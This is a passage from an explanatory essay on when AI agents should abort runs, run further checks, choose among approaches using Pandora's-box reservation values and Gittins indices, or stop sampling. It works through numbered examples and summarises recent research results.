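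The monitors also needed new calibration for each agent. A monitor that Dubey calibrated on runs of a Qwen model raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs of a Llama model and ranked runs no better than chance. More direct evidence was more reliable. In one set of runs where the agent had to report a total, recomputing the total from the tool results caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 correct runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17% of the correct runs.

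### Looking at every step

If a check wrongly flags 5% of healthy runs, ten independent checks will flag about 40% of them at least once. Checks within one run overlap, so the figure is usually lower, but it still exceeds 5% unless every check flags the same runs.

Even with a perfectly calibrated estimate of success, a harness can abort most of the runs that would have succeeded. Suppose that half of all runs succeed, and that the estimate starts at 0.5 and moves in small steps until it reaches 0 or 1. Five runs in six will touch 0.4 at some point, and 40% of those would go on to succeed. A harness that stops at 0.4 therefore aborts two-thirds of the runs that would have succeeded (a third of all runs), not 40% of them. Stopping there may still be right if the fallback is worth more than 0.4 of a success.

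An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often you check it. It starts at 1, is never negative and, in a healthy run, averages at most 1 whenever you choose to stop. The likelihood ratio is an example. At each step of a healthy run, it doubles with probability 0.3 and shrinks to 4/7 of its value with probability 0.7, so on average it stays the same. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1, makes fair bets and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. More generally, by Ville's inequality, the chance that an e-process ever reaches $1/\alpha$ in a healthy run is at most $\alpha$. A harness that aborts only at that level can therefore check after every step and still have a false-abort rate of at most $\alpha$.

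Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply this idea to the scores that a verifier, a second model that rates each step, produces during a run. For each step number, they train a simple classifier on finished runs to estimate the chance of success $g$ from all the scores so far. If a fraction $\pi$ of runs succeed overall, the evidence of failure is

$$M = \frac{1-g}{g} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

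If 60% of runs succeed and $g$ has fallen to 0.2, then $M = 4 \times 1.5 = 6$. The scores need not be independent, because the classifier uses their whole history. But its estimates are imperfect, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the error rate. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore record the highest $M$ in each successful run of a calibration set and choose a threshold that few of those runs exceeded.

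On a set of multi-step questions, with false aborts capped at 40%, this method stopped 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the runs that would have succeeded. Stopping whenever the raw score fell below 0.4 caught slightly more failures (84%) but also stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded. On a set of mathematics problems, the method kept 86% of the right answers while using 84% of the tokens, only slightly more than the roughly 84% of right answers that would have been kept by skipping 16% of the problems at random. The best result was 90% of the right answers for 80% of the tokens.

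### Dividing the budget for false aborts

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, got much larger savings by using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A simple classifier, called a probe, uses these activations to score each run after each of the first six rounds of interaction. The harness aborts the run if the score exceeds that round's threshold. The method targets recall, the fraction of would-be successful runs that survive all six checks.

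Each check can wrongly abort successful runs that the others would pass, so a guarantee for each round doesn't guarantee the same rate for the whole run. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, together they pass 98% if they reject the same runs and 96% if they reject different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore limit the share of successful runs that may be aborted overall and divide that budget among the rounds. An early abort saves more tokens, but the probe may predict failure poorly at that point. With Qwen3-1.7B on a simulated shopping site, it ranked a failing run as riskier than a successful one 59% of the time after the first round and 90% after the third. The researchers tried 46,656 ways of dividing the budget and kept the one that saved the most tokens while meeting the recall target on separate runs. The table compares this division with using the whole budget at the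 best single round.

| Task and model | One check, 90% recall | Six checks, 90% recall | Six checks, 95% recall | Six checks, 97% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 60% | 45% | 32% |
| Crafting game, Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | 35% | 17% | 7% |
| Crafting game, Qwen3-1.7B | 30% | 47% | 27% | 15% |
| Shopping site, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19% | 36% | 21% | 11% |
| Shopping site, Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 25% | 14% | 12% |
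| Shopping site, Qwen3-1.7B | 8% | 55% | 42% | 26% |

*Share of generated tokens saved, from Ruan and colleagues.*

In the best case, the agent kept 90% of its successes while using 40% of the tokens, or about 2.3 times as many successes per token. In the weakest case, it got about 1.2 times as many. Dividing the budget equally among the six rounds saved at most 8% of the tokens. At 95% recall on the shopping site, a monitor of Qwen3-1.7B that used only outward behaviour, such as error messages and output length, saved 10%, compared with 42% for one that used the model's activations. A harness without access to the activations can't use that better signal.

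The reported recall is an average over test runs, and a formal guarantee requires more data. Certifying 90% recall with 95% confidence takes at least 29 new successful runs, none of which the method stops early. Certifying 98% takes at least 149, and 99% takes at least 299. An agent that seldom succeeds provides few such runs. On simulated household tasks, the method saved only 2% at the 95% recall target because Qwen3-1.7B's 106 successes in 477 attempts were too few to set tight thresholds.

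All of these models were small, the runs lasted at most 20 rounds, and the test tasks resembled the training tasks. Ruan and colleagues also did not reuse the saved tokens, so their results don't show whether an alarm should lead to a restart.

### Testing an agent over many runs

Wald's test can also treat whole runs as observations, to check whether an agent's pass rate has fallen after a change to its model or instructions. Independence is then more plausible, since separate runs don't share a history. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tests a pass rate of 90% against one of 80%, with the same error rates as in the first example. Each failed run adds 0.69 and each successful one subtracts 0.12, while the boundaries stay at 2.89 and −2.25. Bhardwaj estimates that a test of fixed size would need about 109 runs. By Wald's formulas, his test needs about 54 on average, whichever rate is true. (Bhardwaj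 gives 52 for the 90% case and 34 for the 80% case, but the 34 is too low.) An agent that never fails would pass after 20 runs, which helps explain how the test could save 78% of the runs in Bhardwaj's experiments.

The pass rate gives the prior odds for deciding when to stop a run, though it can't show whether a particular run is failing. If the pass rate falls from 90% to 75%, the odds that a new run will fail rise from 1:9 to 1:3. With the losses assumed earlier, a harness that had to decide immediately should then abort a run after four straight failures instead of five.

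## When is one more check worth its cost before finishing?

An agent that has finished its work can hand it over or check it first. The value of another check depends on whether the result could change the decision. Because real checks can be wrong, decision theorists distinguish perfect information, which would show for certain whether the work is sound, from sample information, which only changes the probability that it is. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, the practice of valuing information by its expected gain goes back to Schlaifer in 1959. Howard's theory of information value followed in 1966.

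### A test that makes mistakes

Suppose the work is faulty with probability 0.2. Delivering faulty work loses 100, and reworking loses 30. Assume for now that reworking always produces sound work. Without more information, the agent should deliver, because that loses 20 on average and reworking loses 30. If the agent knew whether the work was faulty, it would rework only when necessary and lose 6 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 14, and no check can be worth more than that.

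Now suppose the agent has a test that catches 70% of faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound work.

| Result | Faulty work | Sound work | Chance of a fault, given the result | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test fails | 0.14 | 0.08 | 64% | Rework |
| Test passes | 0.06 | 0.72 | 8% | Deliver |

With the test, the expected loss is 0.22 × 30 + 0.06 × 100 = 12.6. The test therefore reduces the expected loss by 20 − 12.6 = 7.4, and the agent should run it if the time and tokens it uses are worth less than that.

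The same figure comes from counting what the alarms do. Each fault caught saves 70, and each false alarm wastes 30. If $p$ is the chance of a fault, $d$ the share of faults caught, $f$ the false-alarm rate, $L$ the loss from delivering a fault and $R$ the loss from reworking, the test is worth

$$p\,d\,(L-R) - (1-p)\,f\,R$$

which here is 9.8 − 2.4 = 7.4. (The formula applies when the agent would deliver without the test.) If the result is negative, the agent does better to ignore the alarms, and the test is worth nothing.

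A test is also worth nothing if the stakes are too low or too high for its result to change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent that must decide whether to act on a stored belief that may be false. In the example, if a delivered fault loses less than 47, the agent should deliver even after a failed test. If it loses more than 390, the agent should rework even after a pass, because the remaining 8% chance of a fault is too high. The test's value peaks at 14.4, when a fault loses 150, and falls as the loss grows further. So higher stakes don't always justify running the available test. The agent may need a better test, or may do better to skip testing and redo the work.

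### Running a second test

After one pass, delivering has an expected loss of 7.7. A second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first test's, would reduce this to 6.7, so it is worth only 1.0. After two passes, the chance of a fault is 2.7%. A third test on its own is then worth nothing, even if it takes no effort to run, because a failure would raise that chance only to 16%, and reworking is better than delivering only above 30%.

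Repeating a deterministic test exactly is worth nothing at any stage, because it must give the same result. Most second tests fall somewhere between a repeat and an independent test. The figure of 1.0 is based on the second test catching 70% of the faults that the first one missed. If the two tests share some assumptions and the second catches only half of those faults, it is worth nothing because its false alarms outweigh its benefit. It breaks even at about 51%.

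### When the author is also the checker

The first test has the same problem if the agent that did the work also wrote the test. An agent that misunderstood the request may write a test that confirms the misunderstanding. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, in which two things built on one interpretation fail on the same inputs. A second agent's tests help only if that agent doesn't pick up the mistake from the first one's code, explanations or tests. If two checkers each miss 30% of faults, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, and 30% when they miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) warns that the 30% case can nearly happen when both checkers come from the same model family.

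Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect by having five language models write short programs and keeping the programs that gave wrong answers. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as its faulty program or in a fresh one that contained only the task description. The tests from the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and those from the fresh one about 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step or to question their own tests did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code. Writing more tests did not remove it either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many when told to question its own, but still caught fewer faults than it did from the description alone. The difference probably lies in the results the tests specified as correct. In many cases, tests written from the description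 triggered the faulty behaviour less often but were better at detecting that it was wrong.

The rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. Still, with the worked example's losses and false-alarm rate, a test that catches 25% of faults is worth 1.1, and one that catches 14% is worth nothing.

Having a model review finished code may not help much either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Models asked to judge whether a finished implementation was correct were right 53% of the time. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code. The loss from a missed fault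 should therefore include the later work it spoils, so a good check is worth more in the middle of a project than at the end.

### Thinking as a kind of check

An agent can also check its work by thinking about it, for instance by rereading the code or tracing how it would run on an example. This takes time and brings in no outside information, but it can change the agent's mind. Choosing what to think about, and for how long, is called metareasoning. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson applied Howard's idea to computation in 1968, and I. J. Good independently proposed it for chess programs the same year.

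In Russell and Wefald's general framework, computations are actions with a cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their 1991 definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the final decision from performing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. The agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

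*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is usually intractable. The search would also use up computing time, so programs often value each computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) that this single-step assumption is untenable in general, but their Othello program used it to beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions.

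The assumption fails in the worked example. After two passes, a third test is worth nothing by itself, so an agent that judges each test alone delivers without running it. But suppose the agent plans to run a third test and, only if that fails, a fourth. Both fail 2.3% of the time, and when they do, the chance of a fault is 58% and reworking saves 27.6 on average. The plan is therefore worth 0.64 before subtracting the cost of the tests. It needs 1.12 tests on average, so it is worthwhile if each test costs less than 0.57.

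This is the weakness of the one-step rule again. To address it, Hay and colleagues consider any number of further computations, but about only one option at a time. In simulated choices among 25 options, this rule clearly beat the others they tested. For the board game Go, they used rougher estimates of each simulated game's value and saved unused simulations for later moves. Their program won up to 64% of its games against a standard version with the same allowance of simulations.

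Hay and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. After two passes, perfect information is worth 1.9, so if a test costs 0.5, the agent should expect to run at most 3.8 more tests. A particular run can exceed this limit. If the results keep cancelling out, the agent is back where it started, and another test is worth as much as it was then. Since the earlier tests are a sunk cost, the agent may keep testing until the total cost exceeds what the decision was worth, without having made a mistake at any point.

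### Do language models buy the right checks?

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) evaluates seven models on decision problems small enough to solve exactly. In 74 of these problems, the model could pay to test one of two partners before work began. Testing was the best choice in 42 of them. In the other 32, six of the seven models often bought the test anyway, including Claude Sonnet 5 in 29 cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 could not have improved any later decision. In one problem, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by 0.046.

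Some models also skipped tests they should have bought, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of the 42 cases. Models can also overlook information that comes from the work itself. Chu and Huang compared seven pairs of problems in which a model could learn about a partner either by buying an audit or by dividing the work so that the partner's result would be visible. Sonnet bought the audit every time it was available but never chose the informative way of dividing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 97% of all 324 problems, so a current model can do this calculation, at least when the problem states the probabilities and costs.

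In real coding tasks, nobody states what another check is worth, and the benefit of extra tests can be hard to find. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions of four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The number of issues solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant, while the number of model calls or tokens changed substantially for three of the four. An agent that writes no new test files can still run the project's existing tests or try out the program directly, so the result doesn't show that checking is useless.

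### What agents' own checks catch

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, counted checks of every kind. They studied ten agents working through a command line on 89 tasks, with three runs per task. Language models read the record of each run and marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the run up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the solution with the official tests. This let them compare the result of the agent's own first round of checks with the truth. (The marking is imperfect: on 20 runs that people had checked, the three models used were fully right 77–87% of the time.)

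The agents checked their solutions in more than 99% of cases. On average, these checks detected 61% of the faulty solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones, similar to the rates in the worked example. But only 32% of the first solutions were correct, so just 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. If 80% of the first solutions had been correct, as in the example, the same checks would have raised that figure to about 90%. How far an agent can trust a pass therefore depends on the prior odds, as with failed steps during a run.

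The agents repaired only 49% of the errors they detected. A test is worth less if the agent can't fix the faults it finds. In the example, if reworking still lost 30 but fixed a fault only half the time, the value of the test would fall from 7.4 to 0.4. Repair rates ranged from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to 76% for GLM-5.2. Stronger models were often worse at detecting their own errors, perhaps because their errors are harder to see. GPT-5.5 caught 50% of its errors, compared with 70% for Qwen3.5-9B.

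The work that followed the first complete solution raised the average success rate from 32% to 57%. When most first attempts are wrong, even a mediocre check can be worth doing.

The chance of repair also depends on how much detail the alarm gives. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, agents that were told only that their work had failed an outside check fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes in one attempt. When the message named the failing test, they fixed between a quarter and a half. Even the message without the test's name, sent after every failed request, raised the share of chains completed from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke some previously passing tests.

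Training can make a model better at both finding and repairing its own mistakes. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution and GLM-5.2 check and repair it, then trained the small model only on the checking and repair. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose from 46% to 63%. Training on complete GLM-5.2 runs raised it only to 55%, probably because those runs contained GLM-5.2's mistakes rather than the small model's.

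### Requiring evidence before an agent may finish

Another approach is to have a separate program decide whether the agent may finish. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a method of this kind called evidence-carrying termination. Before the run, someone writes a contract that lists what the answer must contain and which calculations the agent may use. The harness records every tool call. To finish, the agent must submit a certificate that links each part of its answer to entries in that record. If the answer is a region's total sales for March, for example, the certificate cites the entries with the sales figures and states that the agent added them up. The checking program, which contains no language model, confirms that the calls succeeded and cover the right region and month, and redoes the sum. If any check fails, the agent receives the reason and has to continue.

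Liu compared this method with an existing controller that had looser rules for accepting an answer, and with a language model that read the whole record and judged whether the agent could stop. The comparison used 22 artificial data tasks. Liu ran each task three times from a point where the evidence was complete and three times from a point where it was not.

| Method | Unsupported finishes (of 66 incomplete starts) | Refusals to finish (of 66 complete starts) | Tasks completed with support (of 132) |
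|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model as judge | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The stricter rule did not reduce the number of completed tasks. It used 0.9 more turns and about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller, which added roughly a quarter of a cent. The language-model judge did reduce the number of completed tasks, because it accepted unsupported answers and rejected finished ones.

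An earlier part of Liu's study also shows that a check can add nothing when other checks already catch the same faults. When Liu removed the step that recalculates values, all 36 answers with an altered value got through. Removing the step that confirms the cited records exist let no faulty answers through, because another check caught the same 36 faults.

These results make the method look better than it is, since Liu designed most of the faults to match what the certificate covers. The program also can't detect a requirement missing from the contract, so a misunderstanding by the contract's author would pass every check. Many tasks have no answer that a program can recalculate. *PRIME* (2026) describes a more flexible rule, in which conclusions range from weak to strong and each requires its own set of recorded checks. An agent that runs out of budget can then report the strongest conclusion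 its checks support, instead of choosing between claiming success and reporting nothing.

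## Which approach should an agent try next, and when should it settle?

When a check shows that a solution is wrong, the agent may have several other approaches available. It must choose which to try next and, once one works, whether to accept the result or look for a better one. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a simple version of this problem two years before his synfuels study.

### Pandora's box

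*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher, Pandora, who faces a set of closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown value. She knows what each box costs to open and how likely its possible prizes are. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and can stop at any time, but she keeps only the best prize she has found. For an agent, each box is an approach, and opening it means trying that approach. An agent that finds three ways to fix a bug submits only one.

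Each box has a reservation value $\sigma$, which solves

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-\sigma)^+] = c$$

Here $X$ is the prize, $c$ is the cost of opening the box, and $(X-\sigma)^+$ is the amount by which the prize exceeds $\sigma$, or zero if it doesn't. If Pandora already holds a prize worth $\sigma$, the average gain from opening the box exactly repays the cost. Her best plan is to open the box with the highest reservation value, and to stop once her best prize is worth at least as much as every remaining reservation value. A fallback, such as quitting or calling a helper, counts as a prize she already holds. (The house seller who should hold out for 80 was following this rule, because 80 is the reservation value of one more offer.)

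Suppose an agent has two approaches:

| Approach | Cost | Payoff if it works | Chance of working | Average net payoff | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100 | 0.2 | 15 | 75 |
| B | 5 | 60 | 0.9 | 49 | 54.4 |

An agent with time for only one approach should choose B. If it has time for both, it should start with A. If A works, the agent stops with 100, and if A fails, it tries B. This plan is worth −5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−5 + 0.9 × 60) = 54.2. If the agent starts with B and gets 60, trying A is still worthwhile, because a 0.2 chance of gaining another 40 is worth 8 and costs 5. It therefore tries both approaches whether or not B works, and the plan is worth 53.2. Both orders lead to the same final prize, but starting with A is better by 1 because it avoids B's cost of 5 in one case out of five.

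In Weitzman's example, one technology is cheaper and quicker to develop than another, pays more on average, and has a better worst case. The agent should still try the other first, because it has a small chance of a very large payoff. A box's worst outcomes don't affect its reservation value, because the reason to open it now is the chance that it will end the search.

Often every success is worth the same amount $R$, as when any correct fix will do. If an approach costs $c$ and works with probability $p$, its reservation value is then $R - c/p$ (as long as that is positive), so the agent should start with the approach that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. With $R = 100$, an approach that works with probability 0.2 and costs 4 has a reservation value of 80, while one that works with probability 0.3 and costs 10 has a reservation value of 66.7. If a helper is worth 70, the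 agent should try the first approach and, if it fails, call the helper without trying the second.

The best order can depend on small probabilities that are hard to estimate. In the table, an agent should try A first only if A's chance of working is above about 11%. If the true chance is 10%, an agent that believes it is 20% will wrongly try A first, but loses only 0.4 on average.

### Why the rule is optimal

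Weitzman proved the rule by induction on the number of boxes. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a shorter argument, which Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2016. It replaces each prize with a capped prize, the smaller of $X$ and $\sigma$, and makes the boxes free to open. In the example, A's capped prize is 75 with probability 0.2, and B's is 54.4 with probability 0.9. The larger of the two capped prizes has an expected value of 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 54.4 = 54.2, which equals the expected value of the best plan.

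$\sigma$ is defined so that the cost of opening a box equals the average amount by which its prize exceeds $\sigma$. Paying that cost is therefore the same, on average, as opening the box for free and giving up any amount of the prize above $\sigma$. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) describes this as deducting the search costs from the box that Pandora finally selects. No plan can be worth more than the average of the best capped prize. A plan is worth less if Pandora sometimes finds a prize above its box's $\sigma$ and then keeps a different one, because she has paid for an excess she doesn't collect.

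An agent following Pandora's rule never passes up a prize above its own box's reservation value $\sigma$. It opens boxes in descending order of $\sigma$, so such a prize also exceeds the $\sigma$ of every box still closed, and the agent stops and keeps it. An agent that starts with B can pass up such a prize. With probability 0.18, B contains 60 and A then turns out to contain 100, so the agent gives up the 5.56 by which B's prize exceeded B's $\sigma$ of 54.4. That loses 1 on average, which is the whole difference between the two orders.

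An agent that looks only one step ahead would start with B, because B has the higher average net payoff. Scully and Terenin (2025) note in *The Gittins Index* that the loss from this approach can be arbitrarily large in some versions of the problem.

### Approaches that unfold in stages

Opening a box reveals everything at once, but an agent usually learns gradually whether an approach will work. The Gittins index, named after the mathematician John Gittins, extends the reservation value to this case. Scully and Terenin explain it as a fair price for giving up. Take one approach in its present state $x$, and suppose that the only alternative is to retire with a fixed payment $g$. If $g$ is small, the agent should keep working, and if $g$ is large, it should retire. The index is the payment at which the two are equally good:

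$$G(x) = \min\{\,g : g \ge -c(x) + \mathbb{E}[V(x';g) \mid x]\,\}$$

Here $V(x';g)$ is the value of the next state when the agent can still retire with $g$ at any later point. This is the Bellman equation for a single approach, with $g$ as the reward for stopping.

In the first worked example, a diagnostic step that cost 10 had a 0.3 chance of leading to a position worth 60. The index g of that approach satisfies 0.3 × (60 − g) = 10, so g is 26.7, the same as the threshold for asking the helper at once. The index rises to 60 after good news and falls below zero after bad news.

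Now the agent also has a second approach, which takes one step, costs 20 and has a 0.25 chance of earning 100. Its index is 20, so the agent should take the diagnostic step first. If the result is good, it should finish the first approach; if not, it should switch to the second. This plan has an expected value of 11.5, compared with 11 for trying the second approach first.

Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that always working on the alternative with the highest index is optimal. For ten approaches with ten possible states each, the agent needs only 100 indices, even though there are ten billion combined states. The original theorem assumes that the alternatives are independent, the problem has no end date, and each period's delay shrinks rewards by the same factor (Banks and Sundaram, 1994, *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*). Scully and Terenin's more general version doesn't require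 discounting if every alternative is sure to finish eventually and its total costs and rewards are finite on average.

Both versions also require that an alternative stays unchanged while the agent works on something else, and that the agent has only one way to advance it. The first requirement ensures that the alternative's index is the same when the agent returns to it. To meet that requirement, a coding agent needs to save a copy of its work before starting on another approach.

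### What breaks the index

Weitzman warned that his rule "does not readily generalize", and several of its conditions often fail for agents.

Approaches to the same task are rarely independent. If two fixes rest on the same guess about the cause of a bug, the failure of one lowers the chance that the other will work. (Retrying the same approach is an extreme case.) The agent can recalculate the indices after each result, but they still leave out what an attempt would reveal about the other approaches. Suppose that exactly one of two approaches works, with equal probability, and that each costs 40 to try and pays 100 if it works. A test that costs 5 would show which one works. The test has a negative index because it has no payoff of its own, so the agent starts with one of the approaches and tries the other if the first fails. This plan has an expected value of 40, compared with 55 for running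 the test first.

Recalculated indices can still work well in practice. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) used them to search for the best settings of an expensive system, where similar settings give similar results. On most problems of moderate difficulty, the method matched or beat the strongest alternatives. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of ways a searcher might learn about the alternatives during the search.

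Switching approaches can also take extra work, such as restoring files or rereading code. If the agent does this work only once, it can count it as part of the new approach's first step. If it must repeat the work each time it returns to an approach, the value of each approach depends on which one it worked on last, so a single number for each is no longer enough. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits with Switching Costs* calls this problem intractable. It uses two indices for each alternative, one for continuing and one for switching to it, but these only partly determine the best plan.

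A deadline can reverse the order. With time for only one attempt, the agent in the example should choose B, although A has the higher index. When each box has its own deadline, researchers have found only approximate rules. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, 2026) gives one that always achieves at least half the value of the best plan, up from a previous guarantee of about a quarter. If delay only shrinks the prizes, *Pandora's Box Problem With Time Constraints* (2024) gives a rule that guarantees about 73% of the best plan's value.

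An agent might also run several approaches in parallel. Trying A and B together always costs 10, so this plan is worth 53.2, which is 1 less than trying A first. But it takes the time of one attempt instead of an average of 1.8, so it is the better plan if the time one attempt takes is worth more than 1.25. An agent that runs approaches in parallel must choose which set to launch together, and an index for each approach doesn't determine the best set.

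Pandora must open a box before she can keep its prize, but an agent can submit a patch without testing it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies this option using the example of a student choosing a school. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and a visit to find out costs 0.25. If the student's fallback is worth more than 4, the student should take it without visiting A. If it is worth between 2 and 4, the student should visit A before choosing. If it is worth less than 2, the student should accept A unseen, because a visit would improve the choice by less than 0.25 on average.

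Now suppose the student has no fallback but has a second offer, from school B, which is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability and also costs 0.25 to visit. The reservation values are 4 for A and 2.5 for B, so under Weitzman's rule the student visits A first. But the best plan is to visit B first. If B is worth 0, the student accepts A without visiting it, and if B is worth 3, the student visits A too. This plan has an expected value of 2.63, compared with 2.56 for starting with A. Doval adds a third school, which the student should visit first. Whether to visit A or B next depends on what that visit reveals, so no order fixed in advance can be optimal.

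Doval shows that no index rule is optimal for this problem in general. Later work proved that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody has an efficient method that always finds the best plan. But according to Beyhaghi and Cai, a simpler plan, in which the agent decides in advance which options it would accept untested, can achieve at least 80% of the optimum.

### Sampling answers until one is good enough

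A language model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. The common best-of-N method generates a fixed number of answers, scores each with a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) and keeps the highest-scoring one. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer as a box. All the boxes are alike, so they share one reservation value and their order doesn't matter. The agent should stop as soon as an answer scores above that value.

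The reservation value depends on how the scores are distributed, which varies from prompt to prompt and is unknown to the agent. Kalayci and colleagues estimate this value during sampling. After a minimum number of answers, their method fits a curve to the upper half of the scores to predict how much better another answer might be. It uses this curve to calculate a deliberately high estimate of the reservation value, and stops once the best answer's score exceeds that estimate. The high estimate reduces the risk of stopping too early when the first few answers don't reflect what the model can do.

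Because scores also have different scales on different prompts, the method compares each answer's score with an estimate of the 99th percentile of the model's scores on that prompt. An answer that scores at or above this benchmark has an acceptance rate of 1, and lower scores have lower rates. Users can set a penalty for each sample or choose a target acceptance rate.

The experiments used 100 prompts from each of two public datasets, AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. For acceptance targets of 0.75 and above, the adaptive method needed 15–35% fewer answers than best-of-N to reach the same average acceptance rate, with the largest savings at the highest targets. When both methods generated the same number of answers on average, the adaptive method found the higher-scoring answer in more than 54% of comparisons (50% would be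 even) for most of the per-answer penalties tested.

The benchmark is relative to what the model can produce, so if the model can't solve a problem, the method eventually accepts one of its better failed attempts. To decide whether to hand the problem over instead, the agent needs an absolute estimate of its best answer's value to compare with the value of the fallback.

### When the scores are wrong

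Kalayci and colleagues measured quality by the reward models' own scores. If a reward model scores some wrong answers too highly, a longer search is more likely to find one of them. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are wrong and score 0, 39% are right and score 1, and 1% are wrong but score 2. The highest-scoring of eight answers is right 91% of the time. The highest-scoring of 100 is right only 37% of the time, which is slightly worse than taking the first answer.

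The result of Pandora's rule here depends on the penalty for each sample. If the penalty is slightly above 0.01, the reservation value is just below 1, so the agent accepts the first answer that scores 1 or 2 and is right 97.5% of the time. If the penalty is below 0.01, the reservation value is above 1, so the agent rejects every right answer and keeps sampling until it finds a wrong one that scores 2. Lowering the penalty therefore makes the result worse, even though the agent follows the optimal rule for the scores it has.

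Kalayci and colleagues' method gives no extra credit for scores above the benchmark. That would solve the problem if the benchmark were 1, but not if it were 2 and sampling took little enough compute. A more general remedy is to replace each score with the probability that an answer with that score is right, estimated from checked answers. A score of 2 would then be worth nothing, and the agent would stop at 1. But the highest scores are the rarest, so a random sample of 100 answers would include only about one of the persuasive wrong ones. The checks should therefore focus on the answers that a long search would select.

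### Choosing which model to evaluate next

Gittins indices can also help a developer choose a language model. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) studies how to choose among many configurations, each combining a model, a way of prompting it and other settings. Running every configuration on every benchmark question is expensive, and a small part of that work may be enough to find a good configuration.

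GittinsEval evaluates each candidate in stages, one batch of questions at a time. A candidate's state is its estimated average score and the number of questions it has answered, and each further batch has a price. Its index is the estimated score plus an adjustment that depends on the price and the number of questions remaining, but not on the score, so a computer can calculate all the adjustments in advance. GittinsEval runs the next batch on the unfinished candidate with the highest index, and it can stop when the highest index belongs to a candidate that has answered every question.

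On four sets of benchmarks, GittinsEval often found a candidate almost as good as the best for 1–2% of the cost of testing everything. With a suitable setting for how much quality is worth relative to money, its stopping rule usually ended the evaluation at 1–10% of that cost.

The optimality theorem applies only if the developer must finish testing a candidate before choosing it. In practice the developer can choose one that is only partly tested, the complication Doval studied. Xie, He and Cao therefore use the index to decide what to test and a separate rule to decide what to recommend. That rule picks the candidate with the highest estimated score after subtracting one standard deviation for uncertainty, so a candidate that did well on only a few questions doesn't win too easily. The method also treats candidates as independent, so a result for one prompt doesn't change the estimate for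 another, even though two prompts for the same model will probably get similar scores.

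## When is starting again better than carrying on?

An agent can also start from scratch with the same approach, since a language model's second run can differ from its first. Most of the theory of restarts comes from computer scientists who studied programs that search for solutions to puzzles and scheduling problems.

### Heavy tails

Suppose a search program needs 1 hour half the time and 100 hours otherwise, for an average of 50.5 hours. If its user restarts it after every unsuccessful hour, each attempt has an even chance of success, so a solution takes two attempts, or 2 hours, on average.

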